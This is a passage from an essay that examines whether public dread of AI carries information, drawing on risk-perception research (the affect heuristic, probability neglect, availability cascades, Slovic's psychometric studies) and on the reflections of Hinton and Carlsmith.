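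They also caution that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling causes the effect. Someone who reads that reactors can fail catastrophically might reason that accidents and clean-up costs make nuclear power less worthwhile, and so rate its benefit lower without relying on feeling. The experiments show that information about risk affects people's judgement of benefit, and in most cases that information about benefit affects their judgement of risk, but they only suggest that feeling is the reason.

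### Do careful thinkers avoid it?

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had some young Swedish adults rate only the risks of 64 activities and others only the benefits. The average ratings had a correlation of −0.86, almost the same as when one group rated both. The negative correlation therefore does not depend on people trying to keep their risk and benefit ratings consistent. But the activities ranged from taking cocaine and shoplifting to reading and drinking water. Cocaine really is more dangerous and less beneficial than water, so a strong negative correlation across such a list does not show that people's feelings misled them.

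Skagerlund and colleagues then gave 41 students three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who resisted more of the tempting answers showed a weaker inverse relation between risk and benefit, with a correlation of 0.44. Controlling for general intelligence reduced the correlation to 0.32, which was barely significant. This suggests that people who check their first reaction rely less on feeling, but the sample was very small, and Skagerlund and colleagues advise caution.

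A much larger survey found nearly the opposite. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including pesticides and vaccines, and about how much they enjoyed thinking hard. They expected keen thinkers to judge harm and benefit more independently. Instead, keen thinkers who saw more benefit to people from pesticides tended to see less harm (a correlation of −0.39). Among those who least enjoyed thinking, people who saw more benefit tended to see more harm (+0.42). The other four technologies showed the same reversal.

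Some of this may come from how people fill in questionnaires. The people who least enjoyed thinking gave average scores of around seven out of eleven to both the benefits and the harms of all five technologies, which could happen if many of them picked similar numbers throughout. Those who most enjoyed thinking gave vaccines 8.7 for benefit to humans and 4.4 for harm. They may have felt warmly about vaccines, but someone familiar with the medical evidence would give similar scores. An inverse relation between benefit and harm ratings is therefore a poor test of whether people have thought carefully.

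The relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is also often weak when people have time to answer. Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2016), in *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, asked British adults about the legal risks and the benefits of unlawfully downloading music and e-books. The correlations were −0.15 and −0.20, close to the −0.12 among the Australian students who were not rushed.

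These experiments suggest that someone who resents what AI has done to illustrators may rate its other dangers higher and its usefulness in medicine lower, only because of that resentment. People who enjoy using a chatbot may likewise underrate its dangers, so the affect heuristic can lead to too much calm as readily as too much dread.

### Vivid outcomes and small probabilities

Dread can focus people on how terrible an outcome would be and distract them from asking how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people tend to disregard the small probability that it will happen. He worried that governments would write laws in response to such fears.

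Part of his evidence was an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical student would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For a loss of $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. The students' answers thus depended heavily on the odds of losing money but only slightly on the odds of a shock. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choices, gives no reason to expect such a large difference between kinds of outcome.

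Sunstein also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Making the risk ten times greater raised the amount by much less than ten times. A gruesome description of the cancer also raised the amount, although the odds were the same.

If dread of AI works like this, people would be about as frightened by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe as by a one-in-ten chance. Their dread would then fail the test of rising and falling with the danger, and it would not help anyone estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

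However, the experiments do not show that strong dread of an unlikely event is always excessive. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths, and few people would call it irrational to be very worried about that. Rottenstreich and Hsee could also identify neglect of probability because they set the odds themselves. The odds of an AI catastrophe are not given in this way, so a critic who says that the public is ignoring a low probability must first show that the probability is low.

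### How alarm spreads

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein explained how these mechanisms in individual minds can add up to public alarm. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A news report makes a danger easier to recall, so more people worry and talk about it, which makes it easier still to recall. Kuran and Sunstein called this process an availability cascade.

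A cascade of public alarm speeds up when people who know little about a danger take other people's concern as evidence that it is real, and when those who have doubts keep quiet to avoid appearing callous or ignorant. Activists, journalists and companies can start a cascade deliberately or keep one going, and politicians who respond to it give reporters something new to cover. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York State.

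A cascade makes agreement look like better evidence than it is. A thousand people who tell a pollster that they fear AI may have judged the risk separately, or they may all be repeating a few news stories. The second possibility is a serious problem for Clark's claim that people know what is going on, because a shared feeling is weak evidence if everyone got it from the same source. Efendic and colleagues also mention later research in which making a danger easier to recall changed people's judgements of risk more than changing their feelings did.

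But accurate warnings spread this way too. A true report about a contaminated well also becomes more familiar each time someone repeats it, and some of the people who repeat it will know nothing about wells. Reassurance can also cascade, when people hide their worries because everyone around them seems relaxed. Kuran and Sunstein therefore explain why the number of worried people is weak evidence about a danger. To find out whether a particular alarm is justified, someone has to trace it to the original report and check whether it is accurate.

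### The road deaths after September 2001

Acting on dread can also be fatal. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal road crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. In 2004 he estimated that about 350 extra people had died on the roads, more than were aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

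The estimate depends on what would have happened without the attacks, and researchers disagree about that. The economist Garrick Blalock and colleagues allowed for factors such as the weather and the economy, and concluded in 2009 that the attacks might have led to as many as 2,300 road deaths. In the same year, the psychologist Jenny Su and colleagues argued that the increase was concentrated in the Northeast, close to the attacks, where police also caught more people driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They thought people were driving worse because of stress, rather than driving more because they were afraid to fly. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that road travel and deaths had also risen far from New York, especially where good roads made it easy to drive.

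Both explanations could be partly right. Some people may also have avoided airports because of the new security queues, which has little to do with dread. There is fairly good evidence that the attacks led to extra road deaths, but it is much less certain how many of those deaths resulted from dread of flying.

The people who switched to driving were probably making a mistake, even though nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan of the University of Michigan calculated in 2003 that disasters on the scale of 11 September would have had to happen about once a month for flying to be as dangerous as driving on rural motorways, which are among the safest roads. This is good evidence that dread can mislead, because researchers could compare the known risks of flying and driving. Nobody can make a similar comparison between building advanced AI and not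 building it.

### The argument from earlier panics

Some writers dismiss fear of AI because people have been afraid of so many other technologies. Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, described the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). As a new technology spreads, people start to worry about its effects on society, especially on children. Politicians respond by asking scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory that carries over from radio to television to smartphones. Before they reach useful conclusions, another technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

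Orben was writing mostly about media and young people. Her main complaint was that research is slow, and she did not claim that every worry was baseless. If scientists always finish too late, they will identify real harms too late, and a technology could do lasting damage while the public moves on to worrying about the next one.

The American investor Marc Andreessen went further. He argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "moral panic", and that AI has set off another. He relied on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper scares. It covers typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, as Daily Maverick describes, and includes alarms about AI going back to the 1950s. Andreessen granted that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic can begin with a legitimate concern, but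 he argued that panic inflates the concern until people can no longer deal with the serious problems.

If every important technology had caused a comparable panic, dread would not help people distinguish dangerous technologies from safe ones. But a collection of scares cannot show that every one did, because it leaves out technologies that arrived quietly. An angry newspaper column from 1900 also does not show how many readers agreed with it. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

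Andreessen also has a financial interest in the argument, because his firm has invested heavily in AI start-ups such as Character.AI, according to Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*. He accuses his opponents of the same thing, writing that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". People on both sides earn money from their positions, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make them false.

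The policy analyst Adam Thierer had made a more general version of the case in 2013, in a law review article on "technopanics", which he attributed to causes such as nostalgia, competition between interest groups and the news media's preference for bad news. He has since applied the same reasoning to AI, and he prefers that governments deal with particular harms as they appear instead of restricting a technology in advance. This is sensible when people can repair the damage afterwards. It doesn't work for existential risk, because it would be too late to respond once the harm appeared, and we cannot learn from earlier panics whether AI carries such a risk.

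### Old stories about new machines

Andreessen also argues that the fear of our own creations turning on us is much older than AI. He traces it to the Greek myth of Prometheus, who gave fire to humans, and to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", in 1920, before anyone had built an electronic computer. In it, artificial workers wipe out almost all of humanity.

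If the public's picture of the danger matches an old plot, that does not suggest people have detected anything about present systems. Someone who has a nightmare about a disobedient robot may have got it from films, and might have had the same dream if AI research had gone nowhere. The schoolteacher's dream that Clark described could easily have come from films too.

The danger can still be real even if the fear of it echoes old myths. People told stories about plagues, which were real, long before they knew about bacteria. A story may also last because it describes a recurring problem, in this case that people sometimes make powerful things they cannot control. Andreessen himself allows that the myths may exist to make people take the risks of new technology seriously, since fire can burn down cities.

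His other reason for dismissing the fear is that AI is a machine, not a living thing, so it cannot want to kill anyone. That would answer someone who imagines a computer coming to life and hating people. But most researchers who worry about losing control of AI are concerned with what a system might do in pursuit of a goal that people gave it, and their argument doesn't require the system to be alive. They could still be wrong, but the history of robot stories isn't evidence that they are.

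### When the diagnosis of bias fails

A quick feeling can rest on sound knowledge, as the neonatal nurses' sense of infection did. Finucane and colleagues did not deny this. They described affect as an efficient shortcut for difficult judgements, and *Risk as Analysis* raises the possibility that quick feelings help people cope with a dangerous world. A psychologist who shows that people judged AI by how they felt about it has explained how they reached their answer, but has not shown that the answer is wrong.

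Commentators forgot this distinction early in 2020. A column published in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) on 1 February partly attributed fear of the new coronavirus to the availability heuristic. It argued that the new disease seemed more threatening than it was because it reminded people of how Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2015 had frightened them.

In a Bloomberg column on 28 February, twelve days before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Sunstein (2020) explained fear of the coronavirus as probability neglect. He wrote that people in his example city were probably much less likely to catch the virus than flu, pneumonia or strep throat, and that telling them so would calm them. He mentioned the human costs of "a possible pandemic", but wanted officials to begin by understanding how much damage probability neglect could do.

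Sunstein may have been right about the risk of catching the virus that week, but he was wrong to use it to judge whether people were too frightened, because infections were growing quickly. If cases double every four days, 100 cases become 3,200 in less than three weeks. Someone who bought extra food on 28 February could have been thinking about the end of March, and a comparison with that week's flu did not address that concern. A contributor to Merion West, who claimed no special knowledge of medicine and was already making preparations, soon dismissed the column as "risk-illiterate nonsense". By late March, Sunstein had changed his position and argued that the numbers supported strict precautions. In June, *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) argued that he had not been justified in applying the concept to the pandemic.

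The public's fear does not show that people judge epidemics well. Many Americans had also been afraid of Ebola in 2014, when very few people caught it in the United States. But in his column, Sunstein reasoned in the wrong order. Probability neglect applies only to unlikely dangers, so he had to assume the danger was small before he could call the fear a bias. He then could not treat the fear as a sign that his assumption might be wrong. Anyone who explains dread of AI as a bias risks the same mistake, unless they have first shown on other grounds that the danger is small.

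## The view that dread measures something experts leave out

In his coronavirus column, Sunstein compared people's chances of catching one disease with their chances of catching others. Someone can accept the comparison and still think it omits something important. Several psychologists and philosophers argue that the public often disagrees with experts less about how many people a technology will kill than about what else makes it dangerous. Their evidence comes mainly from the psychometric paradigm, a research programme in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

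### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used records of the risks people already took to study how safe a technology must be before society accepts it. He concluded that people accept risks roughly a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones others impose on them. But such records show what people put up with, which may not be what they want, so Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. For a study published in 1978, they had 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power.

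*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with nearly the same wording. Some participants ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying, scored the safest 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twenty times as risky got 200. All participants also rated each item from one to seven on nine characteristics: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, how precisely scientists know it, whether skill or care can prevent death, whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

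Averaging the answers gives a table of 270 numbers, which is hard to interpret by eye. Factor analysis summarises such a table with a few dimensions. For example, a school with marks in nine subjects might notice that pupils who do well in algebra usually do well in physics, and that good essay writers usually do well in history. It could then describe each pupil fairly accurately with two numbers, one for mathematical subjects and one for writing.

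Researchers do the same with hazards. They calculate how strongly each pair of scales is correlated across the 30 items. They then find the weighted combination of scales that accounts for the most variation, and a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. Finally, they adjust the two so that each scale is associated mainly with one of them. The researchers choose a name for each combination themselves, since the calculation produces only the weights.

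Fischhoff and colleagues found two factors. A hazard scored high on the dread factor if people thought it killed many at once, a mishap would be fatal, and others dreaded it at a gut level. It scored high on the unknown factor if its risks seemed new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. In later studies, lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits also belonged to the dread factor. For his 1987 article, Slovic mapped 81 hazards from ratings on 18 characteristics. Reactor accidents scored high on both factors, and bicycles scored low on both. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier lay people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

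The name "dread factor" can mislead, because only one of the original nine questions asked about dread. People who felt calm about a hazard could still give it a high score if they thought it could kill thousands.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online and found the same two factors. Participants ranked the risks in almost the same order as in the 1970s. Handguns came first, with an average score of 77, and nuclear power second, with 64, while swimming scored 22 and X-rays 20. Fox-Glassman and Weber note that the actual risks of many of the items had changed since the 1970s. The nearly fixed ranking therefore counts against the idea that the public's sense of risk rises and falls with the danger. It doesn't settle the matter, because a risk can fall a long way without changing places with another, and League members in Oregon may have differed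 from people who do surveys online.

### What people count as risk

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked League members, students, members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors to judge how risky the 30 items were. The table shows where each group ranked five of the items, from 1 (riskiest) to 30 (safest).

| Hazard | League members | Students | Experts |
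|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' risk ratings closely followed technical estimates of how many people each hazard killed per year. Across the 25 hazards with such an estimate, the correlation between estimated deaths and risk ratings was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for League members, and 0.50 for students.

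One explanation is that lay people do not know what kills people. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested this by asking students and League of Women Voters members about 41 causes of death. One group was told that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked to estimate the other causes. People generally knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many.

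The order of people's estimates is more trustworthy than the numbers. When the researchers told a second group about the 1,000 yearly deaths from electrocution instead of the 50,000 from cars, some of its estimates differed from the first group's by a factor of five. In another study, people asked directly how deadly influenza is gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. People who were told that 80 million Americans catch it in a normal year and asked how many die gave answers equivalent to six per 100,000.

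Newspaper coverage probably causes some of the errors in people's estimates of how often things kill. Barbara Combs and Slovic counted the deaths that two American newspapers reported over a year. Among causes that killed equally often, people gave higher estimates for those the papers covered more, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. People's beliefs could also shape the coverage, since editors print what readers already find important.

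Still, ignorance of the death toll cannot explain why League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, because their estimates of how many people it killed in an average year were among the lowest for any item. The researchers also asked how many times more deaths there would be in a disastrous year. Nearly 40 per cent of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. Slovic and his co-authors concluded that the possibility of disaster explained much or all of the gap between the deaths people expected from nuclear power and the risk they saw in it. It explained less for the other items, few of which can cause disasters.

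Across the 30 items, the researchers could predict the average risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95) from four things: the deaths people expected in a normal year, the multiplier for a disastrous year, their dread ratings, and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal. The experts' risk ratings were not related to any of the nine characteristics.

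Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about facts rather than from concerns that experts ignore. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and put the odds against it at about two million to one in a given year. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths is making a factual claim that could be wrong. Another part may come from how people understood the question. Mountain climbing kills few people in total because few people climb, but it is dangerous for those who do. Lay people who rated it riskier than swimming may have been thinking of the risk to each climber, while the experts thought of total deaths in the country. Neither group was necessarily expressing a moral concern.

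### Two dangers to one island

Suppose 1,000 people live on an island. Road accidents kill one of them in an average year. A chemical store has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of exploding and killing everyone. The expected harm from each is one death a year.

Over a century, the road will kill about 100 people, but the island's community will survive. The store has a 90 per cent chance of lasting that century without an explosion and killing nobody. In the other 10 per cent of cases, everyone on the island dies, so nobody is left to rebuild and the islanders' future children are never born. An islander can count the expected deaths correctly and still have a reason to rate the store as the greater risk.

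Now suppose the store belongs to a company on the mainland that takes all the profits and never asked the islanders' permission. The expected number of deaths is still one a year, but most people would think the islanders have a stronger complaint about the store than about the road they built for themselves.

An analyst could add some of this to the calculation by counting the generations who would never be born, but the missing permission is harder to quantify. The concerns can also conflict. The store threatens every islander equally, while the road kills a few and spares the rest, so someone who cares most about sharing danger equally has a reason to prefer the store. Even if the public's idea of risk is "richer" than the experts', a government still needs a way to decide what to do when parts of that idea conflict.

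### What the experts' numbers omit

Slovic concluded in 1987 that lay people lack some information about hazards, but that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts usually leave out, so each side should respect what the other knows. He also thought that people treat accidents as signals about future risk. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system may cause great alarm because it suggests that the operators don't understand it. That is reasonable, since people can learn more about future accidents from the first ones in a new technology than from another train crash.

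Experts can also leave out ways for a technology to fail. *Facts vs. Fears* describes an experiment with diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. Some students saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" from about 8 per cent to 47 per cent, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

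The physicist John Holdren raised the same problem about reactors. He argued that a safety analysis of such a complex system is so likely to contain serious errors that the tiny probability it produces is meaningless. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a one in a hundred chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall yearly chance is then about eleven in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

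People who rate a technology as new and poorly understood are responding to something relevant, but newness is only a rough sign that experts have made a mistake, since experts can analyze an unfamiliar technology carefully. Lay people also tended to underestimate the risks of X-rays, even though X-rays, like nuclear power, involve radiation. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the memory of nuclear weapons may explain why people reacted differently to the two, and that memory is not evidence that reactor engineers have made an error.

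### Emotions as moral perception

Slovic showed that dread goes together with concerns about catastrophe and control, but that alone does not show that anyone should take dread seriously. The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that they should. She rejects the assumption, common in psychology, that emotion and reason are separate systems and that only reason can be right or wrong. On her account, an emotion such as indignation or sympathy is a judgement of value. If a company exposes a town to poison without telling anyone, someone who feels indignant about it perceives that the company has done wrong. A person with no such feelings could list the same facts and miss what is wrong with them. Roeser supports this partly with Damasio's studies of patients with brain damage.

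Roeser thinks our emotions can mislead us about the moral features of a situation, just as we can misjudge a distance. She wants people to correct their emotions by talking to others and imagining how a decision affects them. She proposes using public debates about technology to ask people why they feel as they do, instead of giving in to the feeling or trying to talk them out of it.

The argument works best for emotions that are about a wrong. Others can examine the reason for indignation, such as whether the company told the town. Dread is less clear, because it often has no definite object. It may mix a correct perception that nobody asked for consent with a false belief about how likely a disaster is, and the person who feels it may be unable to separate the two. Moral emotions, like Jonas's heuristics of fear, also don't show how likely a harm is. An islander's indignation about the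 chemical store would be just as justified if the chance of an explosion were half as large.

### Emotions as expressions of culture

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, agrees with Roeser that emotions contain judgements of value but explains the source of those values differently. He builds on the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that people fear whatever threatens their preferred way of life. In the American argument over handguns, some people fear being shot while others fear being unable to defend their families. Kahan thinks statistics rarely settle the matter because each fear expresses a view of what a good society is.

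Kahan and colleagues tested the idea on nanotechnology, which most of their roughly 1,800 American subjects knew little about. Among people who received no information, those with different values had similar opinions of its risks. Others read a short, balanced account of the possible risks and benefits. In this group, people who favoured free markets and traditional authority tended to think the benefits were greater than the risks, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility became more worried.

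If Kahan is right, dread tells us more about the person who feels it than about the technology. Nanotechnology was equally dangerous for both groups, so they could not both have judged the probability of harm correctly. A government might still have democratic reasons to respect people's values. In a reply to Kahan and his co-authors, Sunstein argued that governments should respond to people's values but not to their mistakes about facts, and that cultural loyalty is one cause of such mistakes. Sunstein's principle is sound, but it is hard to apply when people's beliefs about the facts depend partly on their values.

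### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought researchers had exaggerated how much the "dread" and "unknown" factors explain perceived risk. The very high correlations came from averages, such as the average dread and perceived risk of each of 30 hazards. When Sjöberg analysed individual answers, the psychometric scales explained only around a fifth to a quarter of the variation in perceived risk. Cultural theories of the kind Kahan favours explained even less.

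Both results can be correct. Suppose that people's ratings vary for two reasons. One is the hazard's dread score, which contributes a variance (the usual measure of how much numbers are spread out) of 1. The other is everything personal to the rater, which contributes a variance of 4. Averaging over 100 people divides the personal part by 100, because one person's high answer cancels another's low one:

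share explained in individual ratings: 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20 per cent

share explained in averages of 100 people: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.04) = 96 per cent

Sjöberg's objection is therefore serious for anyone trying to explain why one woman is terrified of reactors and her neighbour is not. It matters less for whether the public's dread carries information about technologies, since that depends on differences between hazards, which averages make clearer. But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, so a bias that everyone picked up from the same newspapers would remain in the average.

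Averages can also hide differences between groups of the public. The business club in *Rating the Risks* ranked nuclear power eighth rather than first, and considered pesticides and spray cans much safer than League members and students did.

### Whether experts really judge differently

The well-known contrast between a public with broad concerns and experts who count deaths rests on limited evidence. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that experts are more accurate. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to affect risk judgements, so expertise may not have caused any disagreement.

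According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, only one of these studies, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, had checked the size of people's risk judgements against actual deaths. Its 15 experts included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist. Such people may know a lot about assessing risk but have no special knowledge of surgery or swimming. When Wright and colleagues compared insurance underwriters with university students, both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood.

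Other studies do find a difference. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, reported large differences between how toxicologists and lay people judge chemicals. But the toxicologists' views also differed depending on whether they worked for industry, universities or government, and they disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. Sleboda and Lagerkvist list studies on both sides and call the evidence inconclusive.

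So it is not well established that experts in general think of risk as expected deaths. But official risk assessments do often report expected deaths and leave out consent and fairness, whatever their writers privately feel. And if experts and the public think more alike than Slovic supposed, the public's broader idea of risk looks less like a lay misunderstanding.

### Whether dread adds anything to severity

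Sunstein made a different objection in a 2002 review of Slovic's collected papers. He doubted that the psychometric results reveal a rival kind of rationality, and asked what "dread" adds to the severity of the harm. People dread cancer partly because it often involves long suffering before death. If an analyst already counts the suffering as well as the death, adding a further amount for dread would count the same harm twice. He was also sceptical about "voluntary" risks, since few risks are wholly chosen or wholly imposed, and what often matters is how hard or expensive they are to avoid.

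The four-part prediction of League members' ratings has a related weakness, because a person who has just called nuclear power very risky will probably also say that people dread it. Dread ratings may then predict risk ratings because both record the same opinion, rather than because dread helps cause that opinion. Gregory and Mendelsohn's earlier finding that dread and perceived risk behave differently is evidence that the two are not identical, but it does not show which comes first.

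Sunstein is right that dread should not count as a separate harm if the analyst has already included everything that people dread. But a count of yearly deaths omits the threats to future generations that Gregory and Mendelsohn linked to dread. Dread can therefore prompt analysts to look for missing harms, even if they shouldn't count the dread itself once they have found them. Consent is different, because a risk imposed on people is not necessarily more severe than one they choose.

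### Where AI falls on the scales

Researchers often assume that AI scores high on the characteristics that make people see a hazard as risky. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as new and hard to control, citing earlier work. Their data came from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults. Respondents gave their views of AI's risks and benefits, but did not rate AI against nuclear reactors and X-rays on Slovic's scales.

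Rafe and his co-authors sorted people into groups with similar answers. They called 29 per cent of the public "Extreme Alarm" and 43 per cent "Concerned Pragmatists", and named two smaller groups "Moderate Skeptics" and "AI Ambivalent". The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered dangers on local roads, such as speeding and drunk driving. This pattern did not hold for beliefs about whether AI drives better than people, which depended more on trust.

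Rafe and colleagues take the connection between fear of AI and fear of road dangers as support for Douglas and Wildavsky's theory that a person's worldview shapes all of their fears. The connection could also arise because some people are more anxious in general, or because some choose the strongest answer on any questionnaire. If any of these explanations is right, part of the alarm about AI that polls record would be there whatever AI was like. The rest could still be a response to AI, since a generally anxious person can fear some things more than others.

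*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a German study by Philipp Brauner and colleagues, came closer to the psychometric method by having 1,100 people separately rate 71 statements about what AI might do, in areas from medical care to warfare. Respondents rated how likely, risky and beneficial each outcome was, and how good or bad it was overall. Perceived risk and benefit together explained about 96 per cent of the variation in the overall verdicts, with benefit counting for more. How likely people thought an outcome was had no significant relation to the verdict. Sjöberg's warning applies here because the 96 per cent figure is based on average ratings for each statement, and individuals' verdicts would be much harder to predict. The lack of a link with likelihood is not an error by respondents, since a bad outcome is bad whether or not people expect it.

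Rating each possible use of AI separately makes sense because the term covers systems as different as a spelling checker and an autonomous weapon. Lay people in the 1970s rated reactors and medical X-rays very differently, although both involve radiation. A single rating for AI would probably depend on which system a person happened to think of.

Advanced systems that could escape human control could well score high on both factors. Most people did not choose to have companies build such systems and could not avoid the effects by being careful. The technology is new, its developers cannot fully explain how it works, and the feared accident would harm many people at once. Someone who feels uneasy about AI but cannot describe a disaster could still answer questions about these characteristics, and others could check many of the answers. Accurate answers would be a reason to demand consent,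 independent testing and a way to stop. They are weaker evidence about the chance of disaster, since a technology can be new, imposed on people and hard to understand without killing anyone.

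## The view that feeling lags behind understanding

Geoffrey Hinton could explain the danger of AI but hardly felt it, whereas the schoolteacher in Clark's story sensed danger and may not have been able to say why. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. He left Google in spring 2023 and began to warn that AI systems might take control from people. "Emotionally, I don't believe what I'm saying," he told the New Statesman that May. "I just believe it intellectually." When the interviewer asked what was stopping him from believing it emotionally, he said it was "too awful".

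If most people are like Hinton in this respect, they feel dread only some time after they understand a danger. The public could hear a correct warning, accept it and stay calm until the damage began, so their calm would not be evidence of safety. Relying on dread would then mainly lead people to miss real dangers, whereas Sunstein and Andreessen worry mainly about false alarms.

### Ten years of argument, then a nightmare

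The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a lag of this kind in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He laughed when he first heard about the risk, at a picnic in 2013. He soon took the argument seriously and later worked on it professionally, but he was not afraid. He pictured burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but almost nothing when he thought about AI. Late one night he asked someone at his office how to imagine an AI killing people, and they suggested "whirling knives".

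Carlsmith expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the newest ones in early 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4. He became more worried. He also had a nightmare in which a new AI system was launched and immediately wrote each guest a message showing impossibly detailed knowledge of them. He read his own and thought, "it's just like they said", although he was one of the people who had been saying it.

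His dream resembles the schoolteacher's, but he had it after ten years of hearing and making arguments. A nightmare about AI is therefore not evidence that the dreamer felt the danger before understanding it.

Carlsmith compares himself to a soldier who knew friends would die in the war but is still shocked when it happens, and to a patient who always knew she would die but only feels it when she sees the scan. He also quotes his friend Katja Grace, who says AI risk is abstract only in the way the Second World War was abstract in 1935. These are good examples of how feeling can lag behind danger, but Carlsmith and Grace chose dangers that turned out to be real. Someone who believes a false prophecy without feeling afraid has the same gap between belief and feeling.

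### What a consistent believer can expect

Carlsmith thought his late alarm was probably a mistake, and he used probability theory to explain why. Someone with consistent beliefs cannot expect their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe to rise on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to raise it today.

They can still think that it will probably rise. In Carlsmith's example, a person is 80 per cent sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Their credence today should be:

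(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%

There is an 80 per cent chance that their credence will rise by 8 points, to 50, and a 20 per cent chance that it will fall by 32 points, to 10. The expected change is zero, because the expected rise (0.8 × 8) and the expected fall (0.2 × 32) are both 6.4 points.

Carlsmith has a different mistake in mind. Suppose someone agrees that GPT-6 will probably be very capable. Because it is years away, they guess that if it is that capable, they will put the chance of catastrophe at only 20 per cent. Their overall estimate is 18 per cent. When the model arrives, it is as capable as they expected, but they now put the chance at 50 per cent. Since nothing about the model surprised them, it can't justify the jump. Either their 20 per cent was too low or their 50 per cent is too high.

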